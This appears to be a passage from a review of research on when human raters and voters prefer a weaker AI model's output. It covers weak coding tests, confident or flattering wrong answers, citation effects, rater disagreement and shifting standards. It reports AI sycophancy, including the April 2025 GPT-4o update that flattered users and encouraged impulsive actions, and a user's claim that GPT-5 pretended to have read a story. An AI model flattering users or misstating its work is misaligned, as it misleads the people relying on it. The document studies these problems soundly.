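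In one task, the model had to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The original test tried only a text password. Twenty-five patches passed it but would have failed if the password had been stored as a number, because they didn't convert it to text. It is arguable whether those patches are wrong. The request, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, doesn't mention passwords stored as numbers, so the new test could be called too strict. A good programmer might well handle that case without being asked, but deciding whether to require it is similar to the judgement an auditor makes when checking for overly strict tests.

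The number of weak tests that researchers find depends heavily on their method. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier attempt, reported 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with too few tests, though Yu and colleagues credit it with only 10. Their method strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks.

Human reviewers reject even more of the patches that pass. METR had four maintainers from the same three projects review 296 patches by AI systems, without telling them who or what wrote each one. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. This estimate allows for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had previously adopted. They rejected AI patches for reasons including poor style, damage to other code, and failure to fix the original problem. The models were all from 2024 and 2025, and METR notes that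 they had no chance to respond to the reviewers' comments, as a human contributor normally would.

Some of these objections concern requirements that a test could have checked. In *SWE-Gate*, Li (2026) turned constraints that reviewers had placed on real patches into tests, and included the constraints in the tasks given to models. Of 644 patches that passed the ordinary tests, 221 broke at least one of these constraints. If two patches pass the ordinary tests and a developer prefers the weaker model's patch, the developer may have noticed a constraint that those tests leave out.

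### When better tests change which model is stronger

Tests that are too strict lower a model's score, and tests that are too lax raise it. Both effects are large on SWE-bench Verified. Aggarwal and Hu estimate that accepting the patches that passed their looser tests would raise the score of each of the top 30 systems by 7 to 12 percentage points. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 points under stronger tests written by Yu and colleagues. These errors can partly cancel in a system's total score but still leave many individual patches mislabeled, which matters to anyone who uses test results to label preference pairs.

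Correcting the tests can also change which system ranks as stronger. On the original tests, a system built on ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code ranked first with 78.8%, and one built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro was second with 77.4%. On the stronger tests, the Gemini system rose to first with 65.4% and the Doubao system fell to fifth with 62.2%. If a reviewer had compared the two systems' patches and usually preferred the Gemini system's, most of those choices would have favoured the weaker system by the original scores but the stronger one by the revised scores.

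## Unnoticed errors, confidence and agreement

Most of a chat model's answers can't be checked by running a test, so a rater has to know the subject or look it up to tell whether a factual answer is right. But the rater can see immediately whether an answer is fluent, sounds confident and agrees with the user. Raters can therefore prefer a weaker model's wrong answer because it reads well.

### A wrong answer that is easy to like

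Suppose a user writes that New York must be well to the north of Rome, since its winters are so much colder, and asks whether that's right. The stronger model, by accuracy on factual questions, replies:

> I think it's slightly the other way round. Rome is at about 42 degrees north and New York at about 41. New York's winters are colder mainly because its winds usually come off the continent, while the Mediterranean keeps Rome mild.

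The weaker model replies:

> Exactly! New York lies well to the north of Rome, and that's why its winters are so much harsher.

The second answer is wrong, but it is shorter, sounds more confident and matches what the user already believed. Raters could check it on a map in a minute, but many won't, because the wrong answer is also what most people would guess.

Suppose a share k of raters check the answers and always choose the correct one, while a share s of the other raters prefer the wrong one. The wrong answer then gets (1 − k)s of the votes. If 30% of raters check and 60% of the rest prefer the wrong answer, it gets 42%. With s still at 60%, about 83% of raters would have to check to reduce that to 10%, and the wrong answer gets a majority if fewer than one in six check.

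Paid raters have little time for checking. Hosking and colleagues paid crowd workers £0.30 to score a pair of answers for overall quality and £0.60 to search a pair for errors. The median worker earned more than £13 an hour, which implies less than a minute and a half on the first task and less than three minutes on the second. The second task required reading two answers and looking for up to ten kinds of error in each, using Wikipedia or Google to check facts. Agreement between workers, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error.

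### Answers with planted errors

Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, measured how much raters care about accuracy by having GPT-4 answer 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, with varying kinds of flaws. They left out mathematics, coding and creative writing so that ordinary people could judge the answers. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a correct answer, one with a single minor factual error, one with about three minor errors and one with about three major errors. It also wrote two factually correct answers in a learner's English, one with spelling mistakes and one with bad grammar. It wrote all six answers at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. If GPT-4 left out the intended flaws, the researchers edited the answer by hand.

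The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. Some of the major ones were blatant. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

The researchers recruited 377 crowd workers, who judged 5,280 comparisons, and 20 experts, who judged 200. "Expert" here means someone with at least a master's degree who had attended two tutorials on the task, not a specialist in stress. In another round, raters judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. The table shows Elo scores for eight of the twelve versions.

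| Version of the answer | Crowd, overall | Experts, overall | Crowd, accuracy only | Experts, accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1056 | 1180 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 963 | 1040 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1026 | 1090 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1036 | 1044 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 1030 | 963 |
| Several major factual errors, short | 937 | 832 | 955 | 787 |
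| Spelling mistakes only | 1041 | 1138 | 1028 | 1121 |
| Spelling mistakes only, short | 941 | 986 | 979 | 971 |

Crowd workers rated the longer answers with several major errors at 1025 and short answers whose only fault was spelling at 941. The experts reversed that order, rating them 892 and 986 respectively. However, these answers differed in length and spelling as well as factual accuracy. Among the 100-word answers, crowd workers rated correct ones only 66 points above those with major errors, which corresponds to about 59% of votes if a tie counts as half. The experts' gap was 270 points, or about 83% of votes.

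Crowd workers deducted 121 points from a correct answer for being short, nearly twice what they deducted for several major errors. The experts deducted 133 points for brevity and 270 for the errors. Careless clicking can't fully explain this difference, because it would have shrunk both penalties, and the crowd workers' penalty for brevity was close to the experts'.

When crowd workers judged accuracy alone, short correct answers scored 963 and short answers with several major errors scored 955. This suggests that the workers missed the errors, rather than noticing them and not minding.

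The experts' scores are based on an average of 33 comparisons per version, so chance could easily move each score by 60 points. This makes their preference for the misspelt short answers over the longer false ones uncertain, but the 270-point gap is too large to dismiss. Experts also overlooked some errors, rating answers with several minor errors about the same as short correct ones.

### Confident wording

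Errors are harder to notice when an answer sounds confident. To test this, Hosking and colleagues asked models for summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added a hidden instruction either to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to sound cautious and uncertain.

Crowd workers, who could not see the instruction, then marked whether each answer contained any of seven errors: a false fact, a misreading of the request, a self-contradiction, irrelevant material, wrong formatting, repetition or an unreasonable refusal. An earlier round had also covered harmful content, poor grammar and acting beyond a chatbot's role, but these were too rare to study further. The researchers themselves checked 300 of the answers to estimate the true error rates.

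| Hidden instruction | Answers in which crowd workers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers thought the assertive answers contained the fewest factual errors, although they contained the most. The workers marked errors more than half as often as the researchers did in cautious answers, about a fifth as often in ordinary answers and about a tenth as often in assertive ones.

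The cautious answers tended to be shorter, which probably explains why they had fewer errors. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they describe their labels as an estimate. But their bias would have to be very large to produce the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

Workers seem to have judged the facts partly by their general impression of an answer. The researchers sometimes showed them an answer written for a different prompt, and workers marked it as factually wrong more often, even though the swap hadn't changed its facts. The same habit may lead workers to rate the facts in a confident answer more favorably. If developers train on votes like these, a model may become more persuasive without becoming more correct.

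### Errors in real conversations

Planted errors and hidden instructions are artificial, so Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied ordinary use in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*. They collected just over 5,000 votes on single-turn conversations from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4 Turbo score both answers in each on 29 properties, from friendliness to factual errors. They then used a regression to estimate how often a judge would choose an answer that was better on one property and equal on all the others. A result of 50% means the property makes no difference.

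By this measure, Arena voters chose the answer with fewer severe errors 63% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo did so 76% of the time. For moderate errors the figures were 52% and 58%, and minor errors hardly affected the choices of either. The best of the 31 other language models tested reached only 65% on severe errors, so voters did about as well as most LLM judges of the period.

The comparison favours GPT-4 Turbo, because it labelled the errors itself. Any error it missed when labelling did not count against it as a judge. A voter who noticed such an error and chose the other answer would even look less sensitive to errors. When the researchers reviewed a sample of the labels, they agreed with 85% of the errors GPT-4 Turbo had listed.

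Voters' preferences also depended on the prompt. On knowledge questions, they most rewarded answers without severe errors. When a prompt expressed an opinion, they most rewarded answers that supported it, and when a prompt contained a mistake or a bias, they gave little credit for correcting it. They clearly disliked answers that admitted a limitation, much as Nahar and colleagues' participants disliked refusals.

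These three studies used models that are now obsolete. Current models make fewer blunders of the "Floga" kind, but the errors that remain are probably harder to spot. Nahar and colleagues' participants could tell that false answers were less accurate, but those answers were deliberately false. A good model's single error in a page of sound advice is probably harder to notice.

### Citations that don't support the claim

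Citations from models that can search the web give readers another quick sign of reliability. Readers can easily see that a sentence has a link after it, but checking whether the linked page supports the sentence takes much longer.

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on 13 search-equipped models in the spring of 2025. For about 800 conversations, they had a language model judge whether each cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. They then added the number of citations of each kind to a Bradley–Terry regression of the votes. Users tended to favour responses with more supporting citations (coefficient 0.29) and those with more irrelevant ones (0.27). If the team normalised the counts in the usual way, one standard deviation more of either kind would raise a response's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to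 57%. Contradicting citations had no statistically significant effect.

Supporting and irrelevant citations have nearly equal coefficients, which suggests that voters mostly respond to the presence of a citation. If most voters opened the links, one would expect supporting citations to help much more. However, Miroyan and colleagues stress that their results are correlations, and an answer with many citations may be better in other ways. A claim with an irrelevant citation can also be true, and some of the claims in question were inferences that went slightly beyond the source.

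Voters seem to notice the kind of source an answer cites. Links to technical sites and community blogs were associated with winning, and links to Wikipedia with losing. In one example, the losing answer to a question about sports news cited Wikipedia, while the winner cited a news outlet with more recent information. The voter could tell which source was likely to be current without reading either page.

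The team also had three experts judge 100 of the pairs. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the original user 68% of the time. The other 32% can't all count as user errors, because only the user knew what the question was for.

### Agreement with the user

The weaker model in the Rome example also gained by agreeing with the user. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear rather than what is true or useful.

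Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether the human preferences in the HH-RLHF dataset favour sycophantic responses. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, then fitted a regression that used the labels to predict which response raters preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also tended to prefer truthful responses.

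The team then tested raters with 266 common misconceptions. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. One answer corrected the user and explained why. The other endorsed the misconception. To make this endorsement as convincing as they could, the researchers generated 4,096 attempts and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Crowd workers without internet access usually preferred the correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. The workers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so the experiment measures how well a false argument persuades a bystander. People could be easier to persuade when an answer confirms their own belief.

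Sharma and colleagues also found that a reward model trained partly on human judgements preferred the endorsement to a bare correction 95% of the time. The model usually preferred the correction when it came with an explanation, so some true answers may lose because they are curt.

Users are often right, so a high score for agreement is not by itself evidence of a problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) separated cases where the user's claim was valid from cases where it was not. Gemini 3 Flash judged the validity of each claim and how strongly each answer endorsed it. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

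| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, conclude that the data weaken the simple story that people teach models to flatter them. That seems right for HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, where agreement helped most when the user had a valid or arguable point.

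The Arena column is less reassuring. Its largest figure is for invalid claims about morals and relationships, such as a user's poor excuse for treating a friend badly. The researchers reported any category with more than 100 examples. With only about 100, the margin of error would be around 14 points, so the exact figure may be inaccurate. The direction of the result fits Li and colleagues' finding that Arena voters reward support for their opinions. Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, while HH-RLHF's crowd workers were only playing the part of a user, which may explain some of the difference.

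### Choosing a sycophantic assistant

Arena votes can't isolate the effect of agreeing with the user, because the two models being compared also differ in other ways. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing three assistants built from the same version of GPT-4o and given the same instructions about tone and formatting. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them.

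Five hundred people described a personal situation, talked briefly with each of three unlabelled assistants in random order, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it was the most objective.

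Another of the team's experiments followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it about personal decisions, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. The researchers chose topics where simple approval could do harm. Users of the sycophantic assistant ended up less satisfied with their dealings with other people than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also became almost as inclined to ask the assistant for advice as friends and family. They didn't spend less time with others, and their intellectual humility did not measurably change.

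These negative effects are small, and the satisfaction measure was exploratory. But a rater comparing two replies cannot observe the effects, because they appeared outside the conversation and over several weeks.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found larger effects from less exposure. Participants considered one of four personal conflicts and received either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic reply. The sycophantic reply made them surer that they were in the right, by about 2.1 points on the rating scale, and less willing to repair the relationship, by about 1.3 points. They also rated it 0.6 points higher for quality and were more willing to use the model again. A developer with only the quality ratings would have concluded that the sycophantic reply was better.

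The two studies don't fully agree. In a separate test with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other party more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral assistant did. If the earlier study instead compared sycophantic replies with ones that pushed back, the pushback may account for some of the effect it found.

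### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company added a reward signal to training based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

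Before release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users. Such trials track thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the results were favourable. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company weighed the users' approval against the testers' unease and decided to release the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

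OpenAI at first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its community forum. This is consistent with the experiments on personal advice, in which the replies people liked had drawbacks that showed up elsewhere. OpenAI published no win rates from the trial, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the new version or whether flattery was the reason. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, which users may have liked for good reasons.

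The case shows that voters in a preference test can favour a version that its developer soon judges to be worse. More votes of the same kind would not have helped, because the voters accurately reported what they liked. The testers' remarks were vague but more informative, because the testers had spent longer with the model and were comparing it with a written standard of behaviour.

### GPT-4o after GPT-5

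In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Many users wanted GPT-4o back. Under the hashtag #keep4o they described it as a companion or a substitute for a therapist and called its successors "cold" and "robotic", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users.

Users posted varied complaints about the removal of GPT-4o, and a preference for a weaker model with a warmer manner would explain only some of them. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found signs of emotional attachment in 402, or 27%. Other users had spent substantial time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building prompts and routines around them, and they complained that its removal made that work useless. Some found the new model less creative and less reliable in professional tasks.

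*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) includes another complaint about errors, from a Reddit user who relied on GPT-4o for critiques of fiction and wrote that GPT-5 had pretended to read a story it clearly had not read. The comments collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) range from those of a Japanese user who had cried all morning to those of an English-speaking user who found that GPT-5 sometimes surpassed its predecessor but fell behind competitors' models in other tasks.

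Unlike Arena's voters, who compare models blind, these people knew which model they were using, had not asked for the change, and were used to the old model. People who post under a protest hashtag are also a poor sample of ChatGPT's users, so the 27% doesn't measure how many users were attached to GPT-4o.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports that its researchers knew of no earlier measurement of whether the newer models were less empathetic. Its own clinical assessment found that the models differed in something other than empathy. Users may have noticed a real change but mistaken it for a loss of empathy.

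A blind test could separate tone from habit, but it would have to use the user's existing prompts. A user who has spent a year adapting a prompt to GPT-4o may well get a better answer to it from GPT-4o than from a newer model, and would be right to prefer that answer. A test with freshly written prompts would miss this advantage, which disappears once the user adapts to the new model.

### When warmth deserves the vote

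Raters sometimes have good reason to prefer a warmer answer. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which announced the rollback, still described being supportive as a desirable quality. Someone who writes about a bereavement may not need information, and an accurate reply that opens with a list of practical steps can be the worse one. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, people who discussed a personal situation with the sycophantic assistant reported more emotional support than those who used the neutral one, and about as much practical help.

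Tact can also make a true answer more useful. A novelist may stop reading a critique that calls the first chapter hopeless, but may go on to fix the chapter's problems after hearing what works in it. The reward model's scores hint at something similar, since it penalized bare corrections but mostly not those that came with reasons.

Most of the evidence against sycophancy concerns whether an assistant affirms the user's views. This is separate from warmth, because a friendly answer can still disagree. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all three assistants the same instructions on tone, so their results don't show that a friendly manner does harm.

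In the Rome example, the stronger model could have written, "It's a natural guess, but Rome is actually slightly further north." A rater who prefers that sentence to a blunt "No, that's wrong" is rewarding a real improvement, because the user learns the same fact and is more likely to ask the next question. If the only choices are the blunt reply and "Exactly!", the rater should prefer the blunt one, because the user can put up with its tone, whereas "Exactly!" leaves them with a false belief they have no way of noticing.

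## Who the raters are and what they expect

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One model answers in 356 words with a numbered list of things to consider, and another explains in 53 words that it depends on personal taste. Raters disagreed about which answer was better. The prompt doesn't indicate how much the user wanted to read, so one rater can have good reasons to vote for the stronger model and another can have good reasons to vote for the weaker one.

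### Crowd workers and experts on the same pairs

The necklace pair comes from MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each pair on a five-point scale. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dataset's creators recruited all 189 raters through Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for studies, and decided who counted as an expert based on education.

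The creators assumed that raters within each group did not vary. Jha (2026) tested that assumption in *Whose Gold?* and found that the two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. In some of these cases, one expert presumably picked a winner and the other called a tie, but half the pairs still have no clear expert verdict.

To avoid relying on a tie-breaking rule, Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. Crowd workers and experts gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 pairs. On each of those 265 pairs, one group preferred the weaker model's answer, whichever model that was.

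Pairs on which the raters in each group agree with one another are probably easier than the rest. Over the whole dataset, the two groups chose opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs, depending on the rule for resolving splits within a group. The low figure counts every split group as a tie.

Groups of trained people also differ from each other. Jha examined 246 comparisons where the creators of MT-Bench agreed among themselves, as did the experts they had recruited. The two groups chose opposite winners in 8.5% of them.

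Experts notice more factual errors than crowd workers, so their labels should get more weight when the answers differ in accuracy. When both answers about the necklace are accurate, a rater's university degree is a poor reason to give more weight to their preference for a longer or shorter answer.

An LLM judge's rate of agreement with human raters also depends partly on which raters the researchers hired. Jha tested three open models as judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

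### Why both groups ranked the models identically

Despite these disagreements, the crowd workers and the experts ranked MultiPref's six models in the same order. A model's win rate doesn't depend on which comparisons it won, so disagreements in opposite directions cancel out.

Suppose experts and crowd workers each compare models X and Y on 100 prompts, and both groups prefer X on 60 of them. They could still disagree on ten prompts, with only the experts preferring X on five and only the crowd workers preferring X on the other five. A leaderboard would show the same 60% for both groups, but ten labels in a training dataset would depend on who did the rating. If the experts' five prompts are medical questions and the crowd workers' five are requests for poems, a model trained on the experts' labels would also learn a different standard for medical answers than one trained on the crowd workers'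 labels.

The identical rankings are weaker evidence than they look, because the gaps between neighbouring models are generally large when there are only six. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. The closest two models were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates that they had a 38% chance of swapping places. The chance of at least one change among all six was 28%. It would be 86% for ten models spread over the same range and above 99.9% for twenty. These estimates assume that the shifts are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, but a leaderboard with hundreds of models will almost certainly have neighbours whose order depends on who votes.

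### What raters disagree about

To find out why raters split this way, Zhang and colleagues selected pairs on which raters disagreed about the better response, leaving out pairs where every rater had called a tie or expressed only a slight preference. About 39% of MultiPref pairs qualified, as did 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, where three to five people had scored each response. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who strongly preferred it.

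The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

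One ambiguous prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server's qualities, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. A programmer would probably want the command prompt, but the request allows either. Refusals also divided raters, mainly in MultiPref.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than rater error, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. They inferred the causes from the responses without asking the raters, so whenever two answers differed in length, they could mistake a careless click for a preference about length. They also sampled no more than about 100 pairs per dataset, so the share of disagreements assigned to each cause could easily be off by ten percentage points.

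Some raters may disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Clearer instructions could remove that kind of disagreement, but not differences in taste, such as which poems people enjoy.

Four raters can show only roughly how people's preferences divide. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts. On some pairs, the votes were spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. A developer who hires three people to label such a pair will often get a majority for one answer, but three other people could easily favour the other.

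### Age and other differences between groups

Model rankings can change with the raters when groups of raters have systematically different preferences. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

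Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among the same age groups in Britain, it ranked second and tenth. Many models in the lower half had nearly equal scores, so small changes in score could move them several places, but that would affect the political and ethnic comparisons too. All three researchers work at Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters.

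The models' ranking also changed with the question participants were asked. xAI's Grok 3 ranked second for how well it performed the task and eighth for communication style. On trust, ethics and safety, participants called a tie 65% of the time, compared with 10% when they judged the models overall.

Different groups of raters sometimes rank models similarly. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), individual raters agreed poorly about particular items, but every age, gender and political group ranked the models' persuasiveness in nearly the same order as the raters overall. People may differ less by age about what persuades them than about what makes a conversation pleasant, but the two studies are too different to establish that.

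### The same rater three days later

Two people could disagree because they have different but stable preferences, or because their preferences are unstable. Asking the same person again helps to tell which. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. The prompts came from their own ChatGPT histories, so they knew what they had wanted. In each pair, only one response used personal details about the participant.

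The raters preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% when the original preference was strong and 58.6% when it was slight. With only 75 comparisons, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points if the comparisons were independent, but it is wider because each person contributed several. Some of the 24 mismatches may be second verdicts of "about the same" rather than reversals.

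Even so, a calculation shows how many inversions this much inconsistency could produce. Suppose each person has a settled preference on every pair but expresses it only with probability q, independently on each occasion. The two verdicts match if both express the preference or both miss it, so

match rate = q² + (1 − q)²

A match rate of 68% gives q = 0.8, meaning that a vote reflects the rater's settled preference 80% of the time. If every rater had a settled preference for the stronger model on every pair, the weaker model would still win 20% of the votes. If the settled preference favoured the stronger model on 75% of pairs, the inversion rate would rise from 25% to 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 35%.

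The same 68% could also arise if people were perfectly consistent on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the other 64%, since 36% plus half of 64% is 68%. If all the consistent choices favoured the stronger model, the weaker one would win 32% of votes. Extra raters would help under the first explanation, where the majority of three people with q = 0.8 is right about 90% of the time. On pairs where everyone is guessing, extra raters add expense without making the result more reliable.

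Raters' inconsistency does not always average out. Ghafouri and colleagues examined how consistently people judged similar items in PluriHarms, a dataset of harmfulness ratings. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random noise would have moved the averages less, so the inconsistent raters must have leaned in a particular direction.

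### What people have heard about a model

Expectations can influence ratings even when a person's taste is stable. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models to work with. Before starting, each person saw a page with a model's name, release year and capability scores. The page was accurate for a third of the participants, described a worse model than the one they would use for another third, and described a better one for the rest, so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5.

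Before using it, people who expected the better model rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, and people who expected the worse one rated it at 4.79. Everyone then worked with the model to describe an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Afterwards, the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised its own, but the oversold group's ratings remained higher.

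The quality of the finished work depended on the model's real capability, and the description had no clear effect. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores matched those of human raters about as well as the humans matched one another, which was not very well, so a small effect of the description could have gone unnoticed. Changes in people's impressions depended strongly on whether the model had met their expectations and hardly at all on the quality of the work.

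The description also changed how people used the model. In the acronym task, people who expected a better model sent more messages, kept them shorter, and gave more orders. Those who expected a worse one wrote longer messages and treated the task more as a collaboration. In a long conversation, a model's reputation can therefore affect the prompts it receives as well as the final rating.

Each participant rated only one model, so the experiment did not measure how often a model's reputation changes which of two responses a rater prefers. Morabito and colleagues suggest that Arena's votes also partly reflect voters' expectations, but Arena's voting is blind, which is close to the precaution they recommend.

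### Rising standards

People's expectations of AI in general can also change. To test whether voters had become harder to please, Chen and colleagues analyzed 1,260,967 Arena votes on models that stayed the same. They included dated versions, such as gpt-4-0314, and models with fixed, published weights, but excluded names that could point to an updated model. Their regression compared votes on each pair of models only with votes on the same pair at other times, so the arrival of better models could not directly affect the result.

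From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period. The share rose in every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% across all fourteen.

Voters might have rejected more answers for reasons other than higher standards, so the researchers repeated the analysis on votes where each rival explanation should matter less.

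| Rival explanation | Votes or comparison used | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts became harder | Easy English prompts with a single turn | 1.30 points |
| Companies changed how they ran the models | Pairs of dated OpenAI or Anthropic versions | 1.41 points |
| The website changed | Votes between one page change and the next | 1.03 to 2.61 points |
| Fussier people joined | The same voter over at least a month | 1.90 points |
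| Fussier people joined | The same voter on the same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 points |

New raters also became stricter. On their first recorded vote, people who joined a month later were 1.25 percentage points more likely to reject both answers from the same pair of models.

The checks make it likely that the voters themselves changed, but they have gaps. The records contain no prompt text, so prompts may have become harder in ways the researchers could not measure. The researchers identified voters by network address, which several people can share. They also cannot tell whether voters demanded better answers or just read more closely and found more faults. Nor can they show that better AI caused the change, because the models on Arena improved almost steadily over time, which makes their effect hard to separate from that of other changes over the same period. The data end in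 August 2024, so the current rate of change is unknown.

From January to August 2024, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by about 14 points, while the stronger model's share of the votes that chose one answer showed no trend. The stronger model's share had fallen during 2023, but those months had few votes on a small set of early models.

### When expectations can reverse a comparison

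Chen and colleagues describe a vote with a simple model that explains this difference. A voter sees answers of quality q_A and q_B and has a minimum standard r. If both answers fall below r, the voter rejects them. Otherwise, the voter chooses A when

q_A > q_B

The standard r does not appear in this condition. Raising r makes voters reject more pairs but doesn't change which of two acceptable answers is better. It could still change the stronger model's share of the remaining votes if the newly rejected pairs were unusually favourable to one model. The flat trend in 2024 suggests that this effect was small.

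Ratings from different dates lack this protection. Suppose users accept 80% of model A's answers in January and would have accepted 84% of model B's. B comes out in July, and by then the acceptance rate for any fixed model has fallen by ten percentage points. Users now accept 74% of B's answers, so B looks worse than A did in January, although it is the better model. If people rated both models in July, A would score 70% and B 74%. The same problem arises when a developer turns scores or thumbs-up ratings from different months into preference pairs.

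Old models can serve as a reference for correcting ratings when raters' strictness changes. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change in strictness from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the votes on the model. Across 18 models, this reduced the average rise in rejections from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

Visible names cause a different problem, because a reputation can help one answer and not the other. If e_A and e_B stand for what the rater adds for each model's reputation, the rater chooses A when

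q_A + e_A > q_B + e_B

If a famous model's name adds one point on a ten-point scale, raters will prefer its answer that deserves 6.5 to an unknown model's answer that deserves 7. Better models often have better reputations, so showing raters the names may well reduce how often they prefer the weaker model's response overall. Part of that reduction would come from cases where the less famous model wrote the better answer but lost because raters saw the names.

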